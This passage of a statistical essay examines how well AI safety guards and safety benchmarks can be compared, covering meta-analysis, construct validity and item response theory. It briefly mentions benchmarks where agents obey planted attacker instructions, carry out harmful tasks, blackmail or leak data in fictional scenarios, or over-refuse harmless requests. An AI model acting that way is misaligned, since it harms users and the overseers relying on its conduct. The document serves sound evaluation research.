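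The calculation is easier if we ignore sampling error and treat the seven differences as exact. Then τ is just their standard deviation, 11.3, and SE is 11.3/√7 = 4.3. There are k − 1 = 6 degrees of freedom, because nothing but the mean has to be estimated first, so t is 2.45. The interval is −2.9 ± 29.5, or about −32 to +27. (Using k − 2 gives −34 to +28, and the full formula with the smaller estimate of τ gives −27 to +21.)

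The same calculation for some other comparisons in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* shows how much two similar averages can differ in what they are worth:

| Comparison | Mean difference | Standard deviation | 95% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| NemoGuard minus WildGuard, seven prompt datasets | −2.9 | 11.3 | −32 to +27 |
| The same without HarmBench | +0.6 | 7.2 | −19 to +20 |
| NemoGuard minus WildGuard, seven response datasets | −1.8 | 6.0 | −18 to +14 |
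| Llama Guard 3 minus Llama Guard 4, seven prompt datasets | +3.5 | 1.8 | −1 to +8 |

Llama Guard 3's average lead over Llama Guard 4 is only slightly bigger than WildGuard's lead over NemoGuard. But Llama Guard 3 is ahead on all seven datasets, by 1.5 to 6 points, and sampling error could account for most of the variation in its lead. If the statistical model is right, Llama Guard 3 has about a 94% chance of beating Llama Guard 4 on a new dataset of this kind, while WildGuard has about a 59% chance of beating NemoGuard.

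A buyer choosing between NemoGuard and WildGuard should mostly ignore the averages. The guards differ a lot on most of the datasets, so the buyer needs to find out which kind of dataset their own traffic resembles.

Suppose the buyer runs a public chatbot and thinks that ToxicChat is a close match. Meta-analysis has a formula for how far to move the ToxicChat result toward the overall mean, in order to borrow information from the other datasets. The weight on the overall mean is

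λ = s² / (s² + τ²)

With s = 3.0 and τ = 11.1, λ is 0.07. The estimate of NemoGuard's lead on ToxicChat falls from 4.8 to 4.3, so the buyer learns almost nothing about it from the other six datasets. If τ were 1, λ would be 0.9, and the buyer should trust the average more than the result from the dataset that looks most relevant.

The interval doesn't explain why the guards' ranking changes between datasets, and much of the spread comes from HarmBench, which has no harmless prompts. The interval also assumes a normal distribution, which ignores the maximum F1 of 100. NemoGuard can't win by 27 points on a dataset where WildGuard scores 89. Finally, the interval predicts the difference on another benchmark, and the difference in a product could fall outside that range.

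### Why I² approaches 100% on large test sets

Both τ² and sampling error contribute to the variation in results, and I² can be written as

I² = τ² / (τ² + s²)

where s² is now the sampling variance of a typical dataset. Testing on more prompts shrinks s² but has no effect on τ². Suppose the true difference between two guards varies with a τ of only 1 point:

| Typical standard error | τ | I² |
|---|---|---|
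| 2 points | 1 point | 20% |
| 0.5 points (16 times as many prompts) | 1 point | 80% |
| 0.2 points (100 times as many prompts) | 1 point | 96% |

The last row has the same I² as NemoGuard and WildGuard, since an I² of 96% can occur with a τ of 1 or of 11. But if one guard led by an average of 3 points over seven datasets like those in the last row, the prediction interval for its lead would run from 0.2 to 5.8 points, and a buyer could pick it with some confidence.

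Machine-learning test sets are large by medical standards, so extreme values of Q and I² are common. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (Rohde, Klingwort and Borgs, 2025) combined 195 accuracy results from 20 studies of classifiers that judge whether tweets are positive or negative. Q was 518,042, while sampling error alone would give about 194. I² was therefore more than 99.9%, which shows only that the test sets were big enough to detect the differences.

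The variances that Rohde and colleagues report are more informative. The mean accuracy is 80%, with a confidence interval from 75% to 85%, but the variances imply that a new classifier in a new study could have an accuracy anywhere between about 49% and 98%. The confidence interval therefore greatly understates the likely range of results.

Higgins and colleagues show that a mean can completely hide the spread between datasets. They compared eight real trials of a treatment for critically ill patients, which had no measurable heterogeneity, with 80 invented trials that had widely conflicting results. The two collections had the same mean and standard error.

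Borenstein, Higgins and colleagues wrote a whole paper in 2017 to explain that I² isn't an absolute measure of heterogeneity. In *An absolute measure of heterogeneity for lnOR in meta-analysis* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026), the authors propose one that is. It applies to log odds ratios, which compare the odds of some outcome in two groups:

absolute heterogeneity = τ² / (τ² + 3.29)

This measure replaces the sampling variance in I² with a constant, 3.29. Yang and colleagues treat each yes-or-no outcome as coming from a hidden continuous quantity, such as how much a patient improved, which counts as a "yes" above some cut-off. The constant is the variance of that quantity between individuals on the log odds scale. Because it is fixed, the measure doesn't grow with the size of the studies. In five trials of the antidepressant fluoxetine, τ² was 0.088, so the measure was 0.026.

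This model is useful for guards because its log odds ratio doesn't depend on the cut-off, which can differ between studies. An evaluator could compare two guards' odds of flagging a harmful prompt on each dataset and calculate τ² from the resulting log odds ratios. This requires recall for every dataset, which the Qwen Team didn't publish, and the hidden quantity must still be the same across datasets.

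The labels that come with the measure are less helpful. Yang and colleagues call anything up to 0.2 "low" heterogeneity, using cut-offs borrowed from a scale for agreement between observers. At 0.2, τ is 0.91. If the average odds ratio were 1, a treatment could then multiply the odds of recovery by six in one study and divide them by six in another, a spread few doctors would call low. A prediction interval in the original units avoids this problem because readers can judge whether the range matters.

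### Pooling recall and false alarms together

Medical researchers who combine studies of diagnostic tests generally wouldn't start from F1, the score used so far. They call precision the positive predictive value, and Leeflang, Deeks and Rutjes (2012) explain that the field has discouraged pooling predictive values because they vary directly with how common the disease is. F1 has the same problem because it is calculated partly from precision.

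The standard approach comes from Reitsma, Glas and colleagues (2005), in *Bivariate analysis of sensitivity and specificity produces informative summary measures*. Sensitivity is recall, r. Specificity is the share of healthy people whom the test clears, or 1 − f. Their bivariate model keeps the two as a pair. In its modern form it has two levels:

- Within a study, the number of sick people who test positive follows a binomial distribution with probability r, and the number of healthy people who test positive follows one with probability f.
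- Between studies, the log odds of r and of 1 − f follow a joint normal distribution, with a mean and a variance for each and a correlation between them.

The correlation matters because tests often have an adjustable cut-off. A hospital that calls a blood test positive at a lower level than others do will catch more disease but also wrongly flag more healthy people. Its sensitivity is higher and its specificity lower, so across many hospitals with different cut-offs the two are negatively correlated. Averaging them separately would lose this pattern. *Modelling multiple thresholds in meta-analysis of diagnostic test accuracy studies* describes a closely related model with one parameter for how readily the test comes out positive and another for how accurate it is.

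In medicine, cut-offs usually vary between studies. *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis* (Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 100 recent meta-analyses of diagnostic tests. Of the 83 with enough information to tell, only 20 had the same cut-off in every study.

*Diagnostic Performance of Artificial Intelligence for the Detection and Segmentation of Periapical Lesions* is a recent example that closely resembles a guard evaluation. It pooled seven studies of AI systems that look for damage around the roots of teeth in 3D scans. Average sensitivity was 88% and average specificity was 85%. The two were positively correlated across studies, at 0.62, so differing cut-offs can't have been the main cause of the spread. Some studies reported higher values on both measures, perhaps because their systems were better or their scans were easier. The published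 variances imply that sensitivity in a new study could be anywhere from about 51% to 98%.

For guards, the bivariate model would have some real advantages over averaging F1. HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests would contribute to the estimate of recall and nothing to the estimate of false alarms, which is exactly the information they contain. An evaluator could also take the predicted r and f for a new dataset and calculate F1 at whatever base rate a product has. But the parts of the model don't all have a good counterpart:

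| Diagnostic test | Guard model | How well it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Patient | Prompt or response | Fairly well, though benchmark authors write many of the items themselves |
| Test | Guard | Well |
| The test's cut-off, which varies by study | The guard's threshold or mode | Poorly, since most evaluators keep it fixed |
| Disease | Harm | Poorly, since its definition varies by dataset |
| Reference standard, which decides who has the disease | The dataset's labels | Poorly, for the same reason |

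The most serious problem is in the last row. Mischinger and colleagues define diagnostic accuracy as the ability to tell whether a disorder is present "as defined by a reference standard". If the reference standard changes, recall measures something different.

Medicine has this problem too. *Evaluation of a Rapid Point of Care Test*, a meta-analysis of a rapid HIV test, covered studies that used many different combinations of laboratory tests to decide who was infected, and it treated each combination as the truth. All the combinations were meant to detect the same virus, so when two disagree about a patient, at least one is wrong. But when one safety dataset counts a sex-education answer as harmful and another doesn't, it's quite possible that neither group of annotators made a mistake.

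The model can't detect this on its own. The perfect guard from the severity example, with its cut-off at 0.5, has 71% recall and 100% specificity on the strict dataset, and 100% recall and 71% specificity on the lenient one. A shifting cut-off in the guard would produce the same negative correlation, but here only the annotators' threshold for harm differs. An analyst would probably conclude, wrongly, that the guard needed a better cut-off.

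### Apples and oranges

In 1977 the psychologists Mary Lee Smith and Gene Glass published one of the first large meta-analyses. They combined 375 studies of psychotherapy and found that the average client was better off than 75% of untreated people. The studies covered therapies from psychoanalysis to behavioural training, and outcomes from anxiety to performance at school.

Hans Eysenck, who had argued for decades that psychotherapy didn't work, replied the next year with an article called "An Exercise in Mega-Silliness". He objected that averaging good studies with bad ones lets the bad ones distort the result. He also objected that the studies had too little in common, an argument he developed in later papers. If the treatments, patients and outcomes all differ, the average doesn't measure the effect of any particular treatment on any particular outcome. Critics of meta-analysis usually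 call this combining apples and oranges.

Glass agreed that he was mixing apples and oranges, but said this was sensible for someone who wants to know about fruit. He argued that no two studies are exactly alike, so a rule against combining different studies would forbid all generalisation, and that there would be little point in combining identical ones. Whether the differences matter is an empirical question, which he and Smith tested by recording features of each study and checking whether they predicted its result.

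I think of the dispute as turning on whether anyone has a question about fruit.

A cloud provider that picks one default guard for thousands of customers, whose rules differ about as much as these datasets do, cares about the guard's average performance across all of them. Higgins and colleagues say the same of health services, which may reasonably want to know the average benefit of a treatment. But the average is a poor guide for a single customer with a single policy. Guard developers also rarely do the checking that Glass thought made combining different studies acceptable.

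The *Cochrane Handbook*, the standard manual for medical reviews, sides with neither man completely. It treats pooling as a judgement about a particular question, and advises against it in several situations:

- The studies are so diverse that an average would be meaningless and could hide real differences.
- The studies are biased, in which case pooling compounds their errors and makes a wrong answer look more credible.
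- Researchers have published or reported results selectively.
- The results vary considerably, and especially if they point in different directions.

Higgins and colleagues likewise advise using random-effects analysis with great caution, or not at all, when the direction of the effect varies a lot or when the variation has obvious explanations that the analyst should model. The comparison between NemoGuard and WildGuard meets both conditions. Which guard scores higher depends on the dataset, and base rates, missing categories and strictness could plausibly explain why. The case against pooling is much weaker for Llama Guard 3 and Llama Guard 4, since the same guard scores higher on every dataset.

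### Seven datasets are not a random sample

Nobody drew the seven prompt datasets at random from a population. Random-effects models do not assume that anyone did, although they are easy to misread that way.

Higgins and colleagues reject this reading for medicine too, because researchers design each trial in light of earlier ones. They prefer a weaker assumption, exchangeability, which means that before seeing the results, the analyst expects the true effects to be similar but has no reason to expect any particular one to be larger than another.

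Even this assumption is hard to accept for guards. WildGuard's developers also made WildGuardTest, and NVIDIA made NemoGuard and both Aegis datasets. Anyone who knew that would have predicted that WildGuard would lead on WildGuardTest and NemoGuard on both Aegis datasets. Two of those three predictions are right, but WildGuard leads by 8 points on the original Aegis. An analyst can repair the assumption by adding features to the model, such as whether a guard and a dataset share a developer, a method called meta-regression. But Mischinger and colleagues cite a rule of thumb of at least ten studies for each feature, and there are only seven datasets.

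The datasets aren't independent either. The two Aegis sets come from the same group and use the same general approach to harm. The overlap is worse among the seven response datasets, because the Qwen Team built one of them, Think, by giving the prompts from BeaverTails to reasoning models. If the results on every pair of datasets had a correlation of 0.2, seven datasets would estimate the mean as precisely as 7/(1 + 6 × 0.2) = 3.2 independent ones. Rohde and colleagues handled a similar problem by adding a level to their model so that results from the same study could be correlated. That works with 20 studies but is hardly practical with seven datasets in five or six clusters.

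Seven datasets are also very few for estimating τ. If the true differences are normally distributed and independent, a 95% confidence interval for their standard deviation runs from 7 to 25 points. Including HarmBench raises the estimate from 7.2 to 11.3. The bivariate model would be even harder to estimate, because it has five parameters and only five of the datasets contain any harmless prompts.

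For comparison, *What Survival Benchmarks Don't Tell You* (Dening, Kavak and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods for predicting the time until an event such as death. It used 49 datasets and cites a recommended minimum of 43 for adequate statistical power. It still concludes that single-number summaries hide too much, because the best method depends on features such as dataset size.

More datasets would narrow the uncertainty about τ, but they wouldn't make τ smaller or separate its causes. Higgins and colleagues distinguish diversity, which is real variation in effects, from bias, which comes from flaws in the studies, and only diversity belongs in a prediction. In safety datasets, a difference of policy is diversity and a wrong label is bias. A company choosing a guard should care how the guard would do under another reasonable policy, but not under another set of labelling mistakes. The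 τ of 9 to 11 points for NemoGuard and WildGuard includes both diversity and bias, and F1 scores alone aren't enough to tell how much comes from each.

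## Do benchmarks that claim to measure the same thing rank models alike?

Meta-analysis can show how much results vary between datasets, but it assumes that the datasets measure the same thing. Psychologists can rarely assume this about their tests, because nobody can observe a person's anxiety or intelligence directly and compare it with a score. In the 1950s they worked out how to check a test against other tests, using only the same people's scores on each. The same checks work for benchmarks, with AI models in place of people.

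### Construct validity

An employer might use a puzzle with wooden blocks to choose machine operators. It doesn't matter what the puzzle measures, as long as people who do well at it become good operators. The employer can compare the scores with the criterion, which is the quality of the operators' work.

*Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (Cronbach and Meehl, 1955) uses the term "construct" for an attribute that has no fully adequate criterion. Construct validity is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the attribute it is named for.

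In one of their examples, students' scores on a test correlate at 0.50 with how much their palms sweat when they are told they have failed an exam. (A correlation is 1 when two measures rise together perfectly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one falls perfectly as the other rises.) The test could measure proneness to anxiety or academic ambition, and other correlations can help to decide which. If the test correlates at 0.45 with friends' ratings of tenseness and at 0.68 with an existing anxiety scale, but hardly at all with career aims, anxiety is the better explanation.

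A company with its own content rules and a labelled sample of its traffic can use those labels as its criterion for testing guards, without asking whether they measure a broader construct such as harm. But calling the mean of seven F1 scores "detection quality" is a claim about a construct, because no single dataset's labels define harm for everyone.

If two tests measure the same construct, their scores should correlate. Cronbach and Meehl warn that when they don't, the fault could lie in either test or in the idea of the construct, and the result can't show which. People also have to agree on what the construct is. If one psychologist takes aggressiveness to mean physical assault and another includes repressed hostility, evidence that convinces the second that a test measures aggressiveness can convince the first that it doesn't. The same problem arises when safety datasets differ in whether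 they class financial advice as harmful.

Schimmack argues in *The Validation Crisis in Psychology* that few psychologists have followed Cronbach and Meehl's advice on validating measures, and that the construct validity of many popular measures is therefore unknown.

### Traits and methods

*Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) describes two kinds of evidence that a test needs. Convergent evidence is a high correlation between different ways of measuring the same trait. Discriminant evidence is a lower correlation with measures of other traits.

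In a 1930s test of "social intelligence", the memory, comprehension and vocabulary parts correlated with each other at only 0.23 to 0.31. They correlated at 0.29 to 0.48 with the parts of an ordinary test of mental alertness, so there was little reason to think that social intelligence was a separate ability.

Every score also depends partly on the method of measurement. Two questionnaires may correlate because some people tick "agree" more readily than others, whatever the questions are about. To separate trait from method, a researcher needs at least two traits and must measure each by at least two methods. The table of all the correlations is a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Campbell and Fiske give a small real one, for a test of mechanical and electrical facts that used both verbal and pictorial questions:

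| | Verbal, mechanical | Verbal, electrical | Pictorial, mechanical | Pictorial, electrical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal, mechanical | (0.89) | | | |
| Verbal, electrical | 0.63 | (0.71) | | |
| Pictorial, mechanical | 0.61 | 0.45 | (0.82) | |
| Pictorial, electrical | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.64 | (0.67) |

The numbers in parentheses are reliabilities, which show how well each set of questions agrees with itself.

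The two sets of mechanical questions correlate at 0.61 and the two electrical sets at 0.51, which is convergent evidence. Sets that differ in both subject and format correlate at 0.45 and 0.49, so sharing a subject raises the correlation, though not by much for electrical facts. But sets with the same format and different subjects correlate at 0.63 and 0.64, so format matters more than subject here. Campbell and Fiske found the same pattern in most of the matrices they collected.

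The psychologist Philip Vernon estimated that 61% of the systematic variation in these scores came from something common to all four sets. That could be technical knowledge, perhaps from working in a machine shop, or it could be motivation or skill at multiple-choice tests. We can't tell which from these correlations.

In a guard evaluation, the method includes the dataset's base rate, its prompt style and how people labelled the prompts. SimpleSafetyTests and HarmBench might rank guards alike because both measure harm detection, or because neither contains any harmless prompts.

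### Fifty-three models on 56 benchmarks

Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran the largest recent study of this kind, *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*. They tested 53 general language models (the open ones had 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters) on 17 capability benchmarks and 39 safety benchmarks. They dropped four benchmarks that barely separated the better models and four whose scores depended on whether a model formatted its answer correctly, which left 48.

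Many benchmarks lack a precise definition of what they measure, so Desai and colleagues took each one's stated aim from the paper that introduced it and grouped benchmarks with similar aims under one "assigned concept". They used four capability concepts, such as reasoning and knowledge, and seven safety concepts: refusal, over-refusal, safety detection, bias, ethics, privacy and unsafe behaviour. They then used rank correlation to measure how similarly each pair of benchmarks orders the models.

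Benchmarks of the same capability concept mostly ranked models similarly. Their correlations averaged 0.29 higher than those between benchmarks of the same safety concept. Within refusal, safety detection and bias, the correlations varied widely and were often near or below zero.

Desai and colleagues also analyzed individual answers on the 37 benchmarks with right-or-wrong scoring. They used a simple statistical model that gives each AI model an ability and each question a difficulty. For each pair of benchmarks, they fitted it twice, once with one ability per AI model for both benchmarks and once with a separate ability for each. They hid a fifth of the answers and tested how well each version predicted them, using AUC, the chance that a correct answer gets a higher predicted probability of being correct than a wrong one.

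| Pairs of benchmarks | Gain in AUC from separate abilities |
|---|---|
| Same capability concept | 0.012 |
| Same safety concept | 0.032 |
| One of refusal, one of over-refusal | 0.062 |

Using separate abilities improves prediction nearly three times as much within safety concepts as within capability concepts. All of these gains are fairly small on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1.

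The capability benchmarks did poorly on discriminant evidence because reasoning benchmarks correlated with knowledge benchmarks about as strongly as with each other. This is probably partly due to the range of models, since a model with half a billion parameters will do badly at nearly everything. That range also helps explain why capability benchmarks agree so well. Desai and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't remove the effect of general ability.

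The results don't depend on old models. When Desai and colleagues split the models by release date at October 2024, the gap between capability and safety was 0.21 for the older models and 0.38 for the newer ones.

### The effect of format

Desai and colleagues compared how shared concept and shared format relate to the correlations between the reasoning, comprehension and refusal benchmarks. The formats were multiple choice, short answers that must match a reference exactly, and longer answers that another language model grades. In a regression predicting these correlations, shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and shared concept 0.138. When they distinguished only between grading by a language model and everything else, the coefficient for format rose to 0.526 and the effect of concept disappeared.

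This regression has trouble separating the two influences because language models grade all but one of the refusal benchmarks and none of the reasoning or comprehension benchmarks. The exception is a multiple-choice benchmark from a collection called SG-Bench. Its results resemble those of other multiple-choice benchmarks more than those of the other refusal benchmarks, but it is only one case.

Their comparison of bias benchmarks is cleaner. BBQ and DecodingTrust, for example, both have questions about gender and about race. Scores for different groups on the same benchmark agreed far more than scores for the same group on different benchmarks, with an average difference in correlation of 0.72. If these benchmarks measured gender bias and racial bias, the two sets of gender questions should rank models alike.

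### Benchmarks that ask for a verdict

In three of the benchmarks, which Desai and colleagues grouped as safety detection, models classify text as a guard does. Aegis is the NVIDIA dataset from the guard suite. Civil Comments contains comments from online discussions, and a comment counts as toxic if it is rude or unreasonable enough to make someone leave the discussion. The third is an SG-Bench task in which the model classifies a text as safe or unsafe.

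The weak agreement in this group is limited evidence by itself, because three benchmarks give only three correlations. But differences in format can't explain much of the disagreement, because in all three benchmarks the model chooses from a few fixed labels.

Base rates and metrics probably explain some of the disagreement. About 89% of Civil Comments is non-toxic and the metric is accuracy, so a model that never flags anything would score about 89%. Aegis uses F1, and nearly two thirds of its prompts count as harmful in the version that guard developers use. A model that flags a lot could easily rank high on Aegis and low on Civil Comments.

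### Eighteen models in three different orders

Wang and colleagues compared the rankings from R-Judge, where models judge records of agents' behaviour, with those from two other benchmarks of agent safety. InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has planted in the data it reads. AgentHarm asks an agent to carry out harmful tasks. Here are six of the 18 models that completed all three, with higher scores meaning safer:

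| | R-Judge: harmless records passed | InjecAgent: attacks resisted | AgentHarm: harm avoided | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.04 | 0.32 | 0.89 | 0.42 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 0.40 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| o3-mini | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.87 |
| Nova-Pro | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.42 | 0.72 |
| Mistral-Large | 0.50 | 0.81 | 0.24 | 0.52 |

Llama-3.1-8B is the safest of the 18 models on AgentHarm and the least safe on R-Judge. AgentHarm counts a failed attempt at a harmful task as safe, so a weak model may score well partly because it can't complete the tasks.

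The rank correlation between R-Judge and AgentHarm is 0.02 across 18 models. On the slightly larger sets of models that completed each pair, it is 0.30 between R-Judge and InjecAgent and −0.33 between InjecAgent and AgentHarm. When Wang and colleagues split each benchmark's items into random halves, the two halves ranked the models almost identically. The low correlations are therefore not due to too few test items, and the benchmarks apparently measure different things.

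### Seven models are too few

Wang and colleagues found no trade-off between scores on R-Judge and AgentHarm across 18 models. Their first comparison, of seven models, had given a correlation of −0.64, which suggested that models that refuse harmful tasks also see danger in harmless records.

The rank correlation between two benchmarks that have nothing in common varies around zero by chance. For n unrelated models, its standard deviation is 1/√(n − 1), which is 0.41 for 7 models, 0.24 for 18 and 0.14 for 53. Wang and colleagues drew random sets of seven from their 18 models, and in a quarter of the sets the correlation was at least 0.5 or at most −0.5. Two unrelated rankings of seven models would produce correlations that strong about as often.

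Eighteen models is also a small sample, especially when several come from the same company. Removing one developer's models at a time changed the correlation from 0.02 to values between −0.22 and 0.39.

*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, only 16% of which used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

### General capability as a hidden cause

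Two safety benchmarks can also agree for a reason that has little to do with safety. Suppose scores on each correlate at 0.7 with general capability, and they have nothing else in common. They will still correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. The usual correction is the partial correlation, which estimates how two scores A and B would correlate among models of equal capability C:

partial correlation = (r_AB − r_AC × r_BC) / √((1 − r_AC²)(1 − r_BC²))

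In the example the top of the fraction is 0.49 − 0.49, so the partial correlation is zero.

*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) made this concern well known. Desai and colleagues summarise it as finding that model rankings on many safety benchmarks correlate strongly with a general capability score. A developer could therefore present an ordinary gain in capability as progress in safety.

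The 2026 results support this for some benchmarks. BBQ is often the only bias benchmark that AI companies report for a new model. A typical question says that Maria and John go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might say John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Desai and colleagues found that model rankings by BBQ accuracy correlate more strongly with rankings on reasoning benchmarks than with rankings on other bias benchmarks. The difference in correlation is 0.15 on average.

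The correlation between R-Judge scores and general capability depends on the metric. Wang and colleagues compared R-Judge scores with scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, for 20 models. The correlation was 0.76 for F1 and 0.71 for balanced accuracy, but only 0.16 for the share of harmless records passed. That last correlation had been 0.85 on their first nine models, another result that did not hold when more models were added. R-Judge resembles a guard's task more than any other benchmark in their study, so the 0.76 correlation is a reason to suspect that F1 scores for detecting harm partly measure general capability.

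But more capable models don't do better on every safety test. In Desai and colleagues' data, safety scores for privacy and unsafe behaviour fall as capability rises. One of the unsafe-behaviour benchmarks includes questions about weapons, so a model that knows more looks less safe. Wang and colleagues combined scores on MMLU and GPQA, a test of graduate-level science, and correlated the result with how often models avoided blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The correlation was −0.44 across 21 models and −0.16 across 40, and the uncertainty range for each includes zero.

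Capability is part of what a buyer wants in a guard, because a guard that better understands disguised requests is a better guard. Capability also seems to explain less of the variation among guards than among chatbots. The largest Qwen3Guard is 13 times the size of the smallest, but its average F1 on the seven prompt datasets in strict mode is only 1.5 points higher. ShieldGemma-9B and WildGuard-7B differ by 15 points despite their similar size. Size is a crude proxy for capability, but training data and policy seem to matter more here.

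### When low correlations are fine

Desai and colleagues point out that what counts as safe can depend on the task, the user and the norms that apply, so a safety concept may have several parts that needn't correlate. They don't conclude that the safety benchmarks are badly made. Campbell and Fiske also allowed that two measures of a trait may disagree because the trait isn't a single thing. Scores on eye tests and hearing tests may hardly correlate even if both tests are good, because sight and hearing are different senses.

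A low correlation between benchmarks can mean that they are working as intended. Researchers created over-refusal benchmarks to catch models that reject harmless requests, a problem that refusal benchmarks can't detect. When higher scores mean better behaviour on both types of benchmark, the average correlation between them is −0.42, because models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones.

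Agreement between tests of something narrower can help show whether benchmarks disagree because they measure distinct concepts or because they are bad tests. Wang and colleagues compared AgentHarm with a separate test of whether models comply with harmful requests under jailbreaks. After adjusting for capability, they found a correlation of 0.72 (95% interval 0.17 to 0.97). The strength of the relation is uncertain, but the two tests of harmful compliance do seem to agree, unlike tests of "agent safety" in general.

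The explanation matters for what to do with an average. If some of the tests are bad, the evaluator should remove or repair them, and averaging the rest may work well even if they agree only weakly. Suppose k scores have the same spread, and each pair correlates at r because of one shared trait. The share of the variation in their average that comes from the trait is

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

By the Spearman-Brown formula, if seven datasets have an average correlation of 0.2, the trait they share accounts for 64% of the variance in their average score. With a correlation of 0.5, it accounts for 88%. Cronbach and Meehl likewise thought that low correlations could support a general trait, provided they were consistent. This is a good argument for averaging, but the formula gives the same result when the shared trait is strictness or general capability.

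If the tests are good and measure different things, removing some would lose information, and their average doesn't measure any single attribute. For example, Claude-3-Haiku and Nova-Pro both average 0.66 in the table of agent benchmarks, but a developer worried about planted instructions should prefer Claude-3-Haiku, while one worried about false alarms should prefer Nova-Pro.

Averaging works worst when scores are negatively correlated. If refusal and over-refusal scores have equal spread and correlate at −0.42, their average varies about half as much between models as either score. A model that refuses everything and one that refuses nothing would get the same average. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend reporting capability, robust behaviour and companies' disclosures separately, and the same reasoning applies to different measures of safety.

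### Do guard datasets rank guards alike?

Nearly all of this evidence comes from general language models, and most of it concerns how they behave, so applying it to guards is an inference. Guards' rankings could be more consistent across datasets because guards all do the same task, or less consistent because their developers train them to follow different policies.

Four guards from the Qwen Team's table of F1 scores show what a check would look like:

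| | OpenAI Moderation | WildGuardTest |
|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma-9B | 82.1 | 54.2 |
| NemoGuard-8B | 81.0 | 81.6 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 79.5 | 76.4 |
| WildGuard-7B | 72.1 | 88.9 |

The rank correlation is −0.8. Across all 21 pairs of the seven prompt datasets, the average correlation for these four guards is about 0.2, or about 0.5 without OpenAI Moderation.

Part of this disagreement comes from the testing method, because Google tuned ShieldGemma's threshold to OpenAI Moderation. Four guards are also far too few, since two random orderings of four would correlate at 0.8 or more, positively or negatively, a third of the time. The full table has seven guards from other developers, but that is only as many as in Wang and colleagues' first panel.

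A better study would use perhaps 30 guards, which would reduce the standard deviation due to chance to 0.19. Different sizes of the same guard shouldn't count as separate guards, since they probably make similar mistakes. The evaluator would choose two datasets that both cover, say, sexual content and fraud, with matching harmless prompts for each category. Every guard would then be scored on the four combinations of dataset and category using balanced accuracy.

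That gives a multitrait-multimethod matrix with harm categories as traits and datasets as methods. If guards that do well on fraud in one dataset also do well on fraud in the other, the category scores measure something that isn't specific to one dataset. If their fraud scores correlate more strongly with their sexual-content scores from the same dataset than with their fraud scores from the other, the scores mostly reflect how well the guards match that dataset's style and labels. Averaging all four scores would be easiest to justify if every correlation were high, including those between different categories from different datasets. Even then, the evaluator would have to rule out general capability and strictness as the cause.

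## Does one underlying trait explain the answers to single test items?

Correlations between whole benchmarks don't show whether the items within each benchmark measure the same trait. A benchmark score is a sum of hundreds of single answers, and those answers can have as little in common as the benchmarks do. Suppose a school sets an exam with 50 questions on algebra and 50 on Spanish, and two pupils each get 60 right. One got 48 in algebra and 12 in Spanish, and the other got 12 and 48. The total is correct, and it may predict who passes the year, but it doesn't measure a single ability that the two pupils have in equal amounts.

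### What makes a sum a measurement

Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden (2004), in *The Concept of Validity*, set two conditions for a valid test. The attribute has to exist, and differences in it have to cause differences in the results. A mercury thermometer meets both conditions because a rise in temperature pushes the mercury up the tube. The school exam does not meet them as a measure of one ability, however well its total correlates with other things. Cronbach and Meehl treated validity as how well the evidence supports a reading of the score, whereas Borsboom and colleagues treat it as a fact about the test that evidence only helps us discover.

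On this account, a guard's mean score measures an ability to detect harm only if guards have such an ability and having more of it makes them score higher. This is hard to prove, but researchers can check one consequence. If one trait causes all the answers, the answers of test-takers with the same amount of it should differ only by chance.

Item response theory puts this into a formula. In its two-parameter version, the probability that a test-taker with trait level θ gets an item right is

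P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

The item's difficulty, b, is the trait level at which the chance of success is 50%. Its discrimination, a, sets how steeply the chance rises around that point. Take an item with b = 0.5 and a = 2. A model with θ = 1.5 has a(θ − b) = 2, so its chance of success is 1 / (1 + e^(−2)) = 0.88. Here is the same item next to one of equal difficulty that discriminates less:

| Trait level θ | Item with a = 2 | Item with a = 0.5 |
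|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.12 | 0.38 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.88 | 0.62 |

Models with θ = 0.5 have a 50% chance of getting each item right, so about 25% of them should get both right. If 40% do, something besides θ links the two items. Perhaps both are about medicine, and some models are better at medical questions than others.

When every item has the same discrimination, a special case called the Rasch model, the number of right answers contains all the information about θ that the answers can give. When discriminations differ, a weighted sum does better. But if two traits drive the answers, no weighted sum will recover a single underlying trait.

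Factor analysis is used to work out how many traits are needed to explain a set of scores. The method finds a few hidden variables, called factors, that would reproduce the correlations between the scores. A score's loading is its correlation with a factor, and if there is only one factor, the correlation between two scores is the product of their loadings. Suppose algebra and geometry marks correlate at 0.8, as do Spanish and French marks, while every mathematics mark correlates with every language mark at 0.2. A single factor would have to have loadings of about 0.9 on all four subjects to produce the correlations of 0.8, but then algebra and Spanish would also correlate at about 0.8. They correlate at only 0.2, so a second factor is needed to explain the marks.

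### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues collected answers from 192 chat models to the 5,255 items of eight safety benchmarks (*Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, 2026). They fitted the two-parameter model to each benchmark separately, which gave each chat model one trait estimate per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on the 134 chat models with valid scores for every item.

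One factor explains 47% of the variance in these estimates and fits badly, scoring 0.32 on a standard index of misfit where researchers usually want a value below 0.06. Two factors explain 69%, and three explain 77%. On another index, the three-factor model is the first to pass the usual threshold of 0.95, with a score of 0.97.

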